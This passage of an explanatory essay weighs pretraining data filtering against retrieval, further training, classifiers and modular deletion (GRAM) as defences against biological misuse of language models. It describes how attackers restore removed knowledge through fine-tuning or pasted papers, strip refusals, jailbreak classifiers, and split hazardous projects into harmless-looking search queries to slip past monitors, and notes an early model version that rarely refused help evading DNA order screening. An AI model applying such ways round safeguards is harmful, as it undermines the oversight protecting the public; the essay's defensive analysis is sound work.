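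The language-model experiments also don't test reasoning, since none of the filtered models had reasoning training. The researchers tested whether the models regained facts or fluency in a subject. Nobody has checked whether a filtered model that regains its exam score would still be poor at diagnosing problems in a virology laboratory, or whether the papers that restored the facts would also teach it how such experiments fail.

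### What an attacker doesn't have to restore

Restoring facts to a filtered model takes suitable text, a little computing power, and either enough skill or a good enough coding agent to run the training. The model's general reasoning doesn't need restoring, because the filter never removed it. In the *k* × *r* example, further training would raise *k* from 0.5 back to 0.9, while *r* would be 0.5 both before and after the training, compared with 0.2 for someone working alone.

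Some unlearning methods badly damaged the reasoning of the models that Wang and colleagues tested. An attacker with such a model would have to repair its reasoning as well as restore the removed knowledge. But worked mathematics problems were enough to protect reasoning during unlearning, and if similar material can also repair it, the attacker will find plenty of it publicly available.

The need for data and training skill makes it harder to restore only the knowledge the developer removed. Someone with neither can still ask a filtered model to plan a project or suggest why a cell culture keeps dying.

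## Restoring removed knowledge by retrieval

Retrieval gives a model outside text to read while it answers and leaves its weights unchanged. It is usually the easiest way to supply a missing fact. Further training takes some skill and a collection of text, but a user can paste a scientific paper into a prompt without knowing how to train a model, and a model with a search tool can find the paper by itself.

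### Why a model can use a fact it never learned

Much of the text in pretraining describes things the model has not encountered elsewhere. For example, a story might introduce a dog called Brisk, and a page later the owner calls the dog by name. The model can predict the name only by using the earlier page. After enough practice of this kind, it can use a description of an unfamiliar enzyme in the same way.

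A biology filter leaves nearly all of this practice in place. This is consistent with the filtered models scoring no lower on LAMBADA, a test in which people can guess a passage's missing word only after reading the whole passage.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, drew the consequence for removal. They write it roughly as

M(x) ≈ M̂(context + x),

where M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning, and x is a question about the removed subject. With suitable text in front of it, the unlearned model answers much as the original did. They call this ununlearning, and it applies even to a model that never saw the removed material.

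Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model from which all knowledge of tigers has been removed. The model still has knowledge of cats, size and stripes, so a user can tell it that a tiger is a big striped cat and then ask about tigers. Removing its knowledge of stripes as well would damage its knowledge of zebras. They conclude that developers who want to control what a model helps with must also screen its inputs and outputs. They did not run an experiment to test this argument.

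### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of the biology papers behind WMDP. The questions were meant to be ones an expert could answer without help, and a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test twice, once with only the questions (closed-book) and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt (open-book).

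The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap arose because the best answers draw on both stored knowledge and the supplied text.

Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, worked much better here. Models with circuit breaking often failed to give the right answer even when the abstract stated it, and adding it to a filtered model protected against both versions of the test. But no defence worked when the researchers combined further training with the open-book test. A likely reason is that the training undoes the circuit breaking and the abstract supplies the fact that the filter removed.

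The open-book test makes retrieval easy for the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues compare it to retrieval with a perfect search engine, since the model gets exactly the right passage with nothing misleading or contradictory around it. A real project needs many facts from many sources, and someone has to notice which are missing, find them, and reconcile them.

Small differences between models could matter more on such a project. If it needs 20 facts and a model retrieves each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, the model gets all 20 right 36% of the time. At 90% per fact, that falls to 12%. So a filtered model that is slightly worse at reading about virology could be much worse at assembling a plan, though nobody has tested this. A careful user who checks the answers would narrow the gap.

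### Whether the person could have read the page

O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to counting retrieval as a failure of filtering. If a search tool can find the hazardous text, a person can use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little uplift. For example, their questions were meant to be trivial for non-experts who had the abstract, so anyone with the abstract would hardly need a model to answer them.

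The objection holds for a fact stated plainly on one page, but it is weaker when the relevant papers use terms the person doesn't know, disagree with each other, or each contain only part of the answer. If a model reads 50 public papers and explains how they fit together, the uplift comes from that synthesis, which a novice could not do with the same search engine.

The trial of novices on computer-based biology tasks supports this reply. Everyone could search the internet, yet those who also had models did far better, so access to the sources evidently wasn't enough. But the models were unfiltered, so some of the gain may have come from facts the models had memorised. The models also gave no measurable advantage on the one long problem for which everyone received the key paper.

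*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives a small example of what current models can do with sources. Several models, given tools for searching and reading papers, wrote literature reviews on a harmless laboratory topic, a method for removing human DNA from clinical samples. The molecular biologist Joshua Quick, who knows the subject well, graded the reviews. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%, with high marks for accuracy and synthesis. DeepSeek's review took three and a half minutes and cost five cents.

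A novice would need far longer to write such a review, if they could write one at all. But the test had only one question and one grader, and the models may have been able to answer much of it without searching. A filtered model might have searched for the wrong things or failed to detect errors in a source. Quick marked down Claude Opus 5 for missing inconsistencies in one of its sources, and a model with no background in the subject would presumably miss more.

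### An experiment that would measure the synthesis

The three-group trial proposed earlier would settle much of this if both models could search. It would need fewer participants if each person were tested in every condition. Each person would work through several problems of similar difficulty in a harmless specialty that the filter had removed. They would solve some with a search tool alone, some with the search tool and a filtered model, and some with the search tool and an unfiltered model, in random order.

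Two differences would matter:

- **Filtered model and search, minus search alone.** This is the uplift from a model that has to look up the removed subject. If it is close to zero, the objection is right and retrieval adds little.
- **Unfiltered model and search, minus filtered model and search.** This is what stored knowledge still adds when search is available. If it is close to zero, retrieval has cancelled the benefit of filtering.

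Adding a filtered model without search to the experiment would show how much retrieval restores. In the *k* × *r* example, retrieval restored about 88% of what removing the facts had taken away, but the inputs were invented. This experiment would replace them with measurements.

The specialty would have to be obscure enough that participants knew little about it, and its literature large enough that no single review article answered the questions. Researchers could also record which pages each model opened. If the filtered model failed mostly because it never found the right source, better search tools would make filtering less effective over time. If it found the sources but misread them, filtering would have removed background knowledge needed to understand them.

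### A filtered model with a web browser

OpenAI has tested a filtered model with web access, though not with human participants. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, removed the model's refusals, trained it further on biology and let it browse the web.

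The strengthened gpt-oss scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and led by one point on that test. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group judged the strengthened gpt-oss to be below that level too.

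Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and to the model no longer refusing requests. Only browsing involves retrieval, so the study is good evidence that looking things up helps a filtered model, but it doesn't measure how much.

The strengthened model did well on written biology questions but fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite extra training on that skill. The answers to these troubleshooting tests were hard to look up. For one test, the researchers blocked certain websites. For another, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves that weren't available online. Browsing therefore seems to have helped the model more with facts than with diagnosing failures. Filtering probably wasn't the main reason for the weakness, because o3 also scored below the experts on the unpublished procedures, according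 to METR (2025).

The study also includes a rough comparison of models trained on more and less biology data. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They infer that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

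This is weak evidence against filtering. Halving the amount of text on a subject still leaves the model plenty to learn from, whereas a strict filter tries to remove every document that states a hazardous fact. Wallace and colleagues list the effect of putting the filtered documents back as unknown. They expect it could add something, because they think many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge of the world than on reasoning. That view contradicts premise 1, at least for models of that generation.

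METR reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. OpenAI told METR that it has internal thresholds for the High level but hasn't published them, so outsiders can't judge how far below them the model fell. METR's review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and then publish the result.

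OpenAI released the model partly because other open models were already about as capable. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually pass the High level. They used models from mid-2025, and open models have improved since.

Developers of later models haven't necessarily filtered for biological hazards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit or similar content from the pretraining text, but leaves filters for particular harms to future work.

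### If monitors are needed anyway

Retrieval also leads to an argument that filtering is redundant. Even if a perfect filter removed all hazardous biology from a model and left its other abilities intact, the model could still find the missing facts through a search tool and reason about them. To prevent that, the developer must either train the model to avoid such material or monitor what it looks up and writes. Either safeguard, if it works, would also stop an unfiltered model from passing on what it had memorised, so the filter adds nothing.

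The argument assumes that monitors work nearly all the time. If they sometimes fail, a second safeguard can catch some of what they miss. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case where one safeguard had weakened and another held. SecureBio tested whether OpenAI's model would help someone evade DNA order screening. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused, although previous models had refused. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on this test even without the classifiers.

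Two safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful requests, and filtering makes half of the missed ones useless to the attacker. Then only 2.5% of harmful requests succeed. But someone who gets past the monitor may also be able to have the model search for the missing facts. If search recovers the facts in 90% of the cases where filtering would have helped, 4.75% succeed, which is only slightly less than with the monitor alone. When a model can search freely, a filter and a monitor are therefore much less independent than they first appear.

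A developer who controls the search tool can make the safeguards more independent of each other. An unfiltered model can state a memorised fact without looking it up, so the developer can check only the user's request, the model's reasoning and its answer. A filtered model has to send a query and read a page, and the developer can screen both. *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on safer search agents, compares several methods, including one in which a second model reads each query and skips the search if the query looks unsafe. Like other screening, this check will miss a hazardous project split into harmless-looking queries.

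Monitoring by the company that runs a model can work in practice. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations and published an account of them in September 2026.

The developer can't do this with a downloaded model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the developer can't trace misuse to its source either. The argument that monitoring makes filtering redundant fails here because there is no such monitoring. When people use open models through a hosting company, as in the literature-review test, the host could choose to screen their requests. Tse and colleagues note that running the largest open models takes substantial computing power, but a well-equipped attacker could run them without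 a host.

Someone who downloads a filtered model can still connect it to a search engine or give it a folder of papers, and nobody will monitor what it reads. Filtering then protects only against the use of facts that neither the model nor its user can find.

### Limits on the sources

Anyone who controls a source can make its facts harder to find. This protects against people who search with or without a model, and it works for every model that hasn't already learned the facts. The table shows where a model could get a hazardous fact under each combination of filtering and source control, excluding inference and further training.

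| | Source open to everyone | Source restricted to approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | Memory or search | Memory, if the model trained on a copy |
| Filtered model | Search | Nowhere, unless the user has access |

The two measures are therefore complementary, since filtering limits what a model learns in training and restriction limits what it can look up afterward.

Researchers already restrict some sources. O'Brien and colleagues note that access to the biology papers collected for WMDP requires an application, and they withheld the documents that their own filter removed. Much of that material was harmless, but publishing it would have given others a ready-made collection to train on or search. The documents came from public datasets, so withholding the collection only makes them harder to pick out.

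Restrictions are most promising for data that nobody has published yet, such as new laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a dangerous virus. Restricting a paper after publication does little, because copies remain in libraries and on personal computers, and other papers quote it. Restrictions also have to cover enough of the facts a project needs. If a project needs 20 facts and only one is restricted, someone may find a substitute for it or measure it themselves, though the delay could still make some people give up.

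For closed models, retrieval can also be useful to the developer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology only when it is working for a trusted user, so that a virologist could use the removed knowledge but the public couldn't. Rathi and Radford suggest keeping a separate, fully capable model for such users instead, much as Li and colleagues did. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) already lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a life sciences model.

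A database has some practical advantages over a second model. The developer can add or withdraw individual documents without any training, record who read what, and cut off one user at a time. But the developer couldn't also protect the model with circuit breaking, because that would stop it from reasoning properly about what it reads in the database.

Either arrangement depends on choosing the right users. Vetting would keep out most novices, who have the most to gain from a model's ability to find and explain sources. It would do less to stop a trained biologist with a plausible reason to ask. The five cases Anthropic reported all involved scientists, who are most likely to qualify for access.

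## How much useful science must go, and when the trade is worth making

A filtered model with a search tool can recover many of the facts that its developer removed, and it keeps its general skill at troubleshooting. A developer who still wants removal to provide protection has to remove the ordinary biology that teaches a model how experiments fail, and then scientific reasoning itself. Each step makes the model less useful to everyone, not only to attackers.

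### From weapons-related facts to scientific reasoning

The table extends the *k* × *r* example, again with invented inputs. The model can search in every row, so *k*, the chance that a person has the facts, is 0.85. *r*, the chance of solving the problems that arise, falls as the developer removes more. For comparison, a person succeeds with probability 0.10 alone and 0.45 with the full model.

| What the developer removes | *r* | Success | Share of uplift gone | Who else loses |
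|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related facts | 0.5 | 0.425 | 7% | Some virologists and public health workers |
| Ordinary laboratory biology as well | 0.3 | 0.255 | 56% | Most biologists, many doctors and students |
| Scientific reasoning as well | 0.2 | 0.17 | 80% | Nearly every user |

Removing only weapons-related facts takes little away from most scientists. The narrow filters that researchers have tested did not measurably reduce models' general abilities, but nobody checked how useful the filtered models would be to a working virologist.

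Weakening a model's help with failed experiments would mean removing far more of its useful scientific knowledge. Experiments fail in the same ways in cancer research and in undergraduate practicals, so the developer would have to remove methods sections, protocol collections and laboratory forums. Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered medical questions poorly, which gives an idea of what losing a whole field does to a model.

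Even this broader protection might not last, because people can search for published advice on failed experiments as easily as for any other published text. If searching raised *r* from 0.3 to 0.45, success would be about 0.38, and the broad filter would remove only 19% of the uplift. Honest scientists could search for the advice too, so they would also lose less.

Removing scientific reasoning from a model is self-defeating. A developer would have to filter out much of the mathematics and programming data that helps teach it, and then skip the reasoning training. The result might resemble the unlearned models that scored zero on mathematics. A developer who wanted a model that couldn't reason could train a small one for much less money. Most users, including any attackers, would choose another model.

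### Why Anthropic preferred classifiers

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained in a 2026 post on X why the company decided against filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei saw the appeal of a model that knows little about a dangerous topic, since neither a jailbreak nor the theft of its weights would make it helpful. But Anthropic had found that removing only information directly related to these weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do. Wei expected the effects to shrink further as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried to filter for this, but the filtering didn't provide enough assurance against misuse.

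Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that success would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. It wasn't clear to Anthropic that the reduction in risk would outweigh the lost benefits to the life sciences. The company instead chose its deployment classifiers, Constitutional Classifiers. Wei argued that these classifiers defend well against misuse and are easier to adapt to new threats and jailbreaks. Wei didn't rule out filtering for other purposes, such as removing papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

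Wei gave no numbers and didn't describe the experiments, so outsiders can't check the judgement. It is compatible with the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues had reported for Anthropic's filter in 2025. That reduction amounted to three points on a multiple-choice test, whereas Wei wanted a model to be unhelpful for weapons even when it could search, which is a much higher standard.

Anthropic's threat model also favours classifiers. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes a non-expert would need persistent guidance, with dozens of queries over weeks or months. Such guidance presumably includes a lot of troubleshooting. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the safeguards aren't intended to stop someone from extracting a single, commonly available fact.

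A classifier can block help with a failed experiment on a dangerous virus and allow the same help with a harmless one. In the *k* × *r* example, it lowers *r* only where *r* is dangerous, which no removal method has yet been shown to do. But the classifier has to recognise the virus, and a user may disguise it.

### The Claude Opus 4 system card

One participant in an online discussion of Wei's post claimed that Anthropic had already filtered Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below its threshold for weapons risk, and hadn't clearly succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model confirms only that Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds.

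The card lists methods for cleaning and filtering the training data, "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean a filter for hazardous biology, but Anthropic doesn't say so there. Data filtering is also absent from the table that matches the company's deployment safeguards to the standard they are meant to meet.

The card's test results are more informative about whether knowledge is the right target. In the trial of bioweapon planning, people with Opus 4 scored 63% on average and people with only the internet scored 25%. This 2.5-fold improvement was close to 2.8-fold, the limit below which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable. Opus 4 also did substantially better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on long virology tasks. But it did no better on 33 questions about bioweapons knowledge, where it beat the experts on 17 and Sonnet 3.7 beat them on 18.

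So the model became better at planning and long tasks without any measured gain in knowledge of weapons. This is limited support for premise 1, because Anthropic considers the scores on the 33 questions unreliable and Opus 4 had improved in some other areas of biology. Anthropic also examines whether failures on long tasks come from weak long-term reasoning, gaps in biological knowledge or trouble using the software environment. Publishing how often each cause occurred would help to show what removing knowledge could achieve.

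### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence before anyone became more or less confident in filtering. O'Brien asked several questions about Anthropic's work:

- How much neighbouring dual-use knowledge, which has both good and bad uses, did the models lose as their dangerous capabilities fell?
- Did the filter consist of a simple list of banned words, or of several stages?
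- If harmless knowledge suffered, did Anthropic try to repair it by fine-tuning on additional safe data?
- Did Anthropic replace the removed documents with harmless ones on neighbouring subjects?
- Did the tests resemble textbook questions, or did experts design tasks in which the model had to act?
- Did Anthropic run these experiments at all, or extrapolate from simpler ones?

Replacing the documents that a broad filter removes could greatly reduce the loss of useful knowledge. O'Brien reported that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology in *Deep Ignorance* prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. But the method works by teaching the model more ordinary biology, so if the added text includes laboratory practice, it will preserve the troubleshooting skill that critics of filtering worry about.

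O'Brien agreed that it would be hard to remove knowledge precisely with crude filters, but argued that researchers don't yet know how precise a filter can be. O'Brien thought the team's results suggested that a model could keep a college-level understanding of biology while losing dangerous capabilities. The research groups EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to measure how filtering's effects change with model size but lacked the computing power. O'Brien hoped they could do so in 2026, and urged Anthropic to publish any such results of its own.

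O'Brien also questioned whether one model has to serve everyone. If a fairly small group of scientists needs the hazardous knowledge, and the risk comes from the general public, a developer could pretrain a model on filtered data and then make two versions. More than 99% of users would get the general version, which might cover biology up to the first year of a doctorate. The developer would further pretrain the specialist version on the removed documents and other sensitive material, and only people who had registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

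Attackers can exploit how easy it is to retrain a filtered model, but this would also let developers produce the specialist version at low cost. Rathi and Radford found that developers can still align a token-filtered model on the removed subject, so developers could presumably train the general version to answer a virologist's questions with a referral to the specialist version.

The plan would spare registered scientists most of the loss that filtering causes. It doesn't resolve Wei's concern about tools, because the general version could still search for the information it lacked. O'Brien's evidence comes from small models and exam questions, while Wei was describing what Anthropic would need from a frontier model. O'Brien and Wei could both be right about the models they studied.

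### One training run, several versions

An AI company whose model covers several sensitive subjects might want a different version for each group of users, but training each one separately would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get many versions from one training run. The company AE Studio developed the method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), with Anthropic.

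Each layer of a typical language model contains a large block of units that processes its input. GRAM adds a small extra block, or module, for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is then

*h*<sub>out</sub> = Σ *m*<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>),

where E<sub>1</sub> is the main block and the other E<sub>i</sub> are the modules. Each *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the block is on and 0 if it is off, and the main block is always on.

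When a batch of training text is labelled "virology", the model uses both the main block and the virology module to predict it. The virology module learns from every such batch, but in the main experiment the rest of the model learned from only about half of them. On general text, the main block always learns and a randomly chosen module is sometimes active too, so that the model works well with or without that module. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes much of the specialised knowledge.

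Roland and colleagues first tried this on children's stories with a model of 26 million parameters. Their main experiment used a model of 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored each version by its compute ratio, the fraction of its training run that an ordinary model needed to predict a subject equally well. A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing, and a lower ratio means more is missing.

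Deleting a module removed about as much knowledge of a subject as filtering that subject out of the training data, and performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's. Four modules can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. Deletion also held up as well as filtering against further training on about half a million tokens, whereas an unlearning method lost most of its effect. That attack was small, however, since O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text against their filtered models.

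GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. On subjects the model was meant not to know, the compute ratio was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. A filter treats unlabelled virology as general text, so the whole model learns from it. GRAM switches on every module for unlabelled text, and the researchers think the virology module absorbs most of the virology because it has already specialised. This would be useful for web text, which nobody can label perfectly. But a ratio of 0.60 still leaves the model with a lot of knowledge, and the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document.

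Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With the modules off, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments. But they note that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and they tested how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help anyone do a task.

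Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

Search could undermine GRAM just as it undermines filtering. In an online discussion of GRAM, Roland and colleagues argue that removal would still help even if a model could work out hazardous instructions from a large supply of virology text. This is because the developer of a closed model could monitor that text, and the attacker would need more computing power to process it than to ask a model that already knew the subject.

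### Whether troubleshooting could have its own module

GRAM depends on labels, and troubleshooting is harder to label than virology because it occurs in every subject. A developer could label all text about diagnosing failures, including programming forums and repair manuals. The resulting module might hold much of the model's general skill, but switching it off would harm nearly every user.

A module for troubleshooting in hazardous virology would be more useful. A classifier could pick out passages for it from existing papers, so nobody would have to write dangerous examples, as they might for unlearning. Deleting the module could remove specialised knowledge of how virology experiments fail, and so lower *r* for virology alone. But the main block would still learn the general method of troubleshooting from the rest of the training data, and could apply it to virology when a user or a search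 tool supplied the facts.

The absorption that makes GRAM robust to missing labels could also remove useful science. Advice on keeping cells alive is similar whether or not the cells contain a dangerous virus. If the virology module absorbed some of this ordinary advice, deleting the module would make the public version worse at harmless laboratory work.

Roland and colleagues also don't know whether post-training, which includes reasoning training, would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. If a developer left the virology module on while rewarding good reasoning about biology, the main block might learn some of what the module was meant to contain.

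Researchers could test this harmlessly with the Lisp module, because debugging is a kind of troubleshooting. They could train a larger GRAM model to follow instructions, switch off its Lisp module and ask it to repair faulty Lisp programs, once without help and once with a Lisp manual in the prompt. If the manual restored most of its ability, the module had mainly held facts, and the debugging skill had stayed in the main block. If the model still failed with the manual but could repair programs in other languages, the module had also held some of the skill.

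### Closed and open-weight models

The value of removal depends on what other safeguards already achieve. Suppose they stop a share *c* of attempted misuse, and removal would stop a share *s* of what remains. Removal then prevents

(1 − *c*) × *s*

of the total. An open-weight model that someone runs privately has no monitor, so *c* is zero and removal prevents the full share *s*. If a closed model's monitors stop 95% of misuse, removal prevents only a twentieth as much. The same broad filter would cost science about as much in either case, so it could be worthwhile for an open-weight model and a bad bargain for a closed one.

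Nobody knows the value of *c*, but Anthropic has published some evidence about it. In a public test of earlier classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work, and the answers they extracted usually lacked detail. The classifiers that Anthropic deployed were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to beat.

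Longer projects give a monitor more chances to detect misuse. If each of 40 harmful queries independently had a 10% chance of detection, the monitor would catch at least one 98.5% of the time. This calculation fails if someone finds a jailbreak that works on every query, which is the main threat Anthropic's safeguards target. The company acknowledges offering less protection where a small amount of guidance would be enough. Filtering or unlearning could help there, and also if someone stole the weights, since the thief could run the model without a monitor.

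A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can't rely on monitors, so it has to either remove the hazardous knowledge or withhold the model. Roland and colleagues suggest that a company could delete GRAM's sensitive modules before publishing a model and keep the complete version on its own servers for approved users.

Narrow filtering takes few resources and has had little measured effect on general ability, so it seems worthwhile for open-weight models even if it prevents only a small share of misuse. Broad filtering is harder to justify. A biologist could restore the missing knowledge with public papers and a fairly small amount of further training, which limits the loss to science, but an equally skilled attacker could do the same.

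### Novices, experts and approved users

Removing knowledge from a model is most useful against novices, the group that Anthropic's threshold for Opus 4 concerns. The company's next threshold concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, such as help designing new weapons. These programmes can employ their own experts and retrain a model on their own data, so removing knowledge would do much less to stop them.

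Among honest users, virologists lose the most when advanced virology is removed from a model, because few members of the public need it. Giving virologists special access reduces that loss. Anthropic already exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifier blocks, but it still monitors their use and can restore the blocks if it suspects misuse. Such exemptions cost much less than building a second model, but they leave the hazardous knowledge in the version that everyone else uses.

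Vetting also hinders some scientific work. To qualify, an organisation must have an established relationship with Anthropic and pass checks of its legitimacy, security and compliance record. A large vaccine company could probably meet these conditions more easily than a new laboratory or a student working alone. If developers removed all practical laboratory biology from their public models, far more people would have to apply, many of them for routine work.

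### What developers disclose

OpenAI has been unusually explicit about filtering for biological risk. According to its gpt-oss model card, quoted in Fortune (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused its existing filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright.

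Descriptions of 2026 models are less specific. Anthropic describes the filtering for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the same general terms as for Opus 4. It also reports that Sonnet 5.5 has the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. These descriptions don't reveal whether a Claude model's training data contained hazardous biology. OpenAI's statement is clearer, but it leaves out how much text the filter removed and how much ordinary biology was lost as a result. Publishing both figures, along with scores for virology and for harmless laboratory work, would let outsiders judge the trade without learning what the hazardous documents contained.

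### When rivals don't filter

Filtering by one developer protects less if people can download a capable unfiltered model from another. In the *k* × *r* example without search, the success rate was 0.45 with the full model and 0.25 with the filtered one. If an older, unfiltered model gives 0.35, an attacker will choose it over the filtered one, so filtering lowers their chances by 0.10 instead of 0.20.

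They could also use both models, getting facts from the older one (*k* = 0.9) and help with troubleshooting from the newer one (*r* = 0.5), which brings success back to 0.45. Many facts stay useful for years, while models' reasoning has been improving quickly, so an old model could remain a good source of facts long after its reasoning was out of date. This works only if the older model knows the facts and the user can recognise its mistakes. A filter that only one developer uses therefore protects best against misuse of knowledge that no downloadable model has learned, such as recent or restricted findings.

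A developer whose open-weight model is clearly more capable than its rivals has a stronger reason to filter, because no other model is an equally good substitute. If other developers also filtered their new models, facts discovered later would be harder to get from any model, though the old models would remain available.

These arguments support a narrow filter, which has little downside even if rivals don't adopt one. A broad filter would give biologists a good reason to switch to an unfiltered competitor. The developer could then lose their business while attackers switched too.
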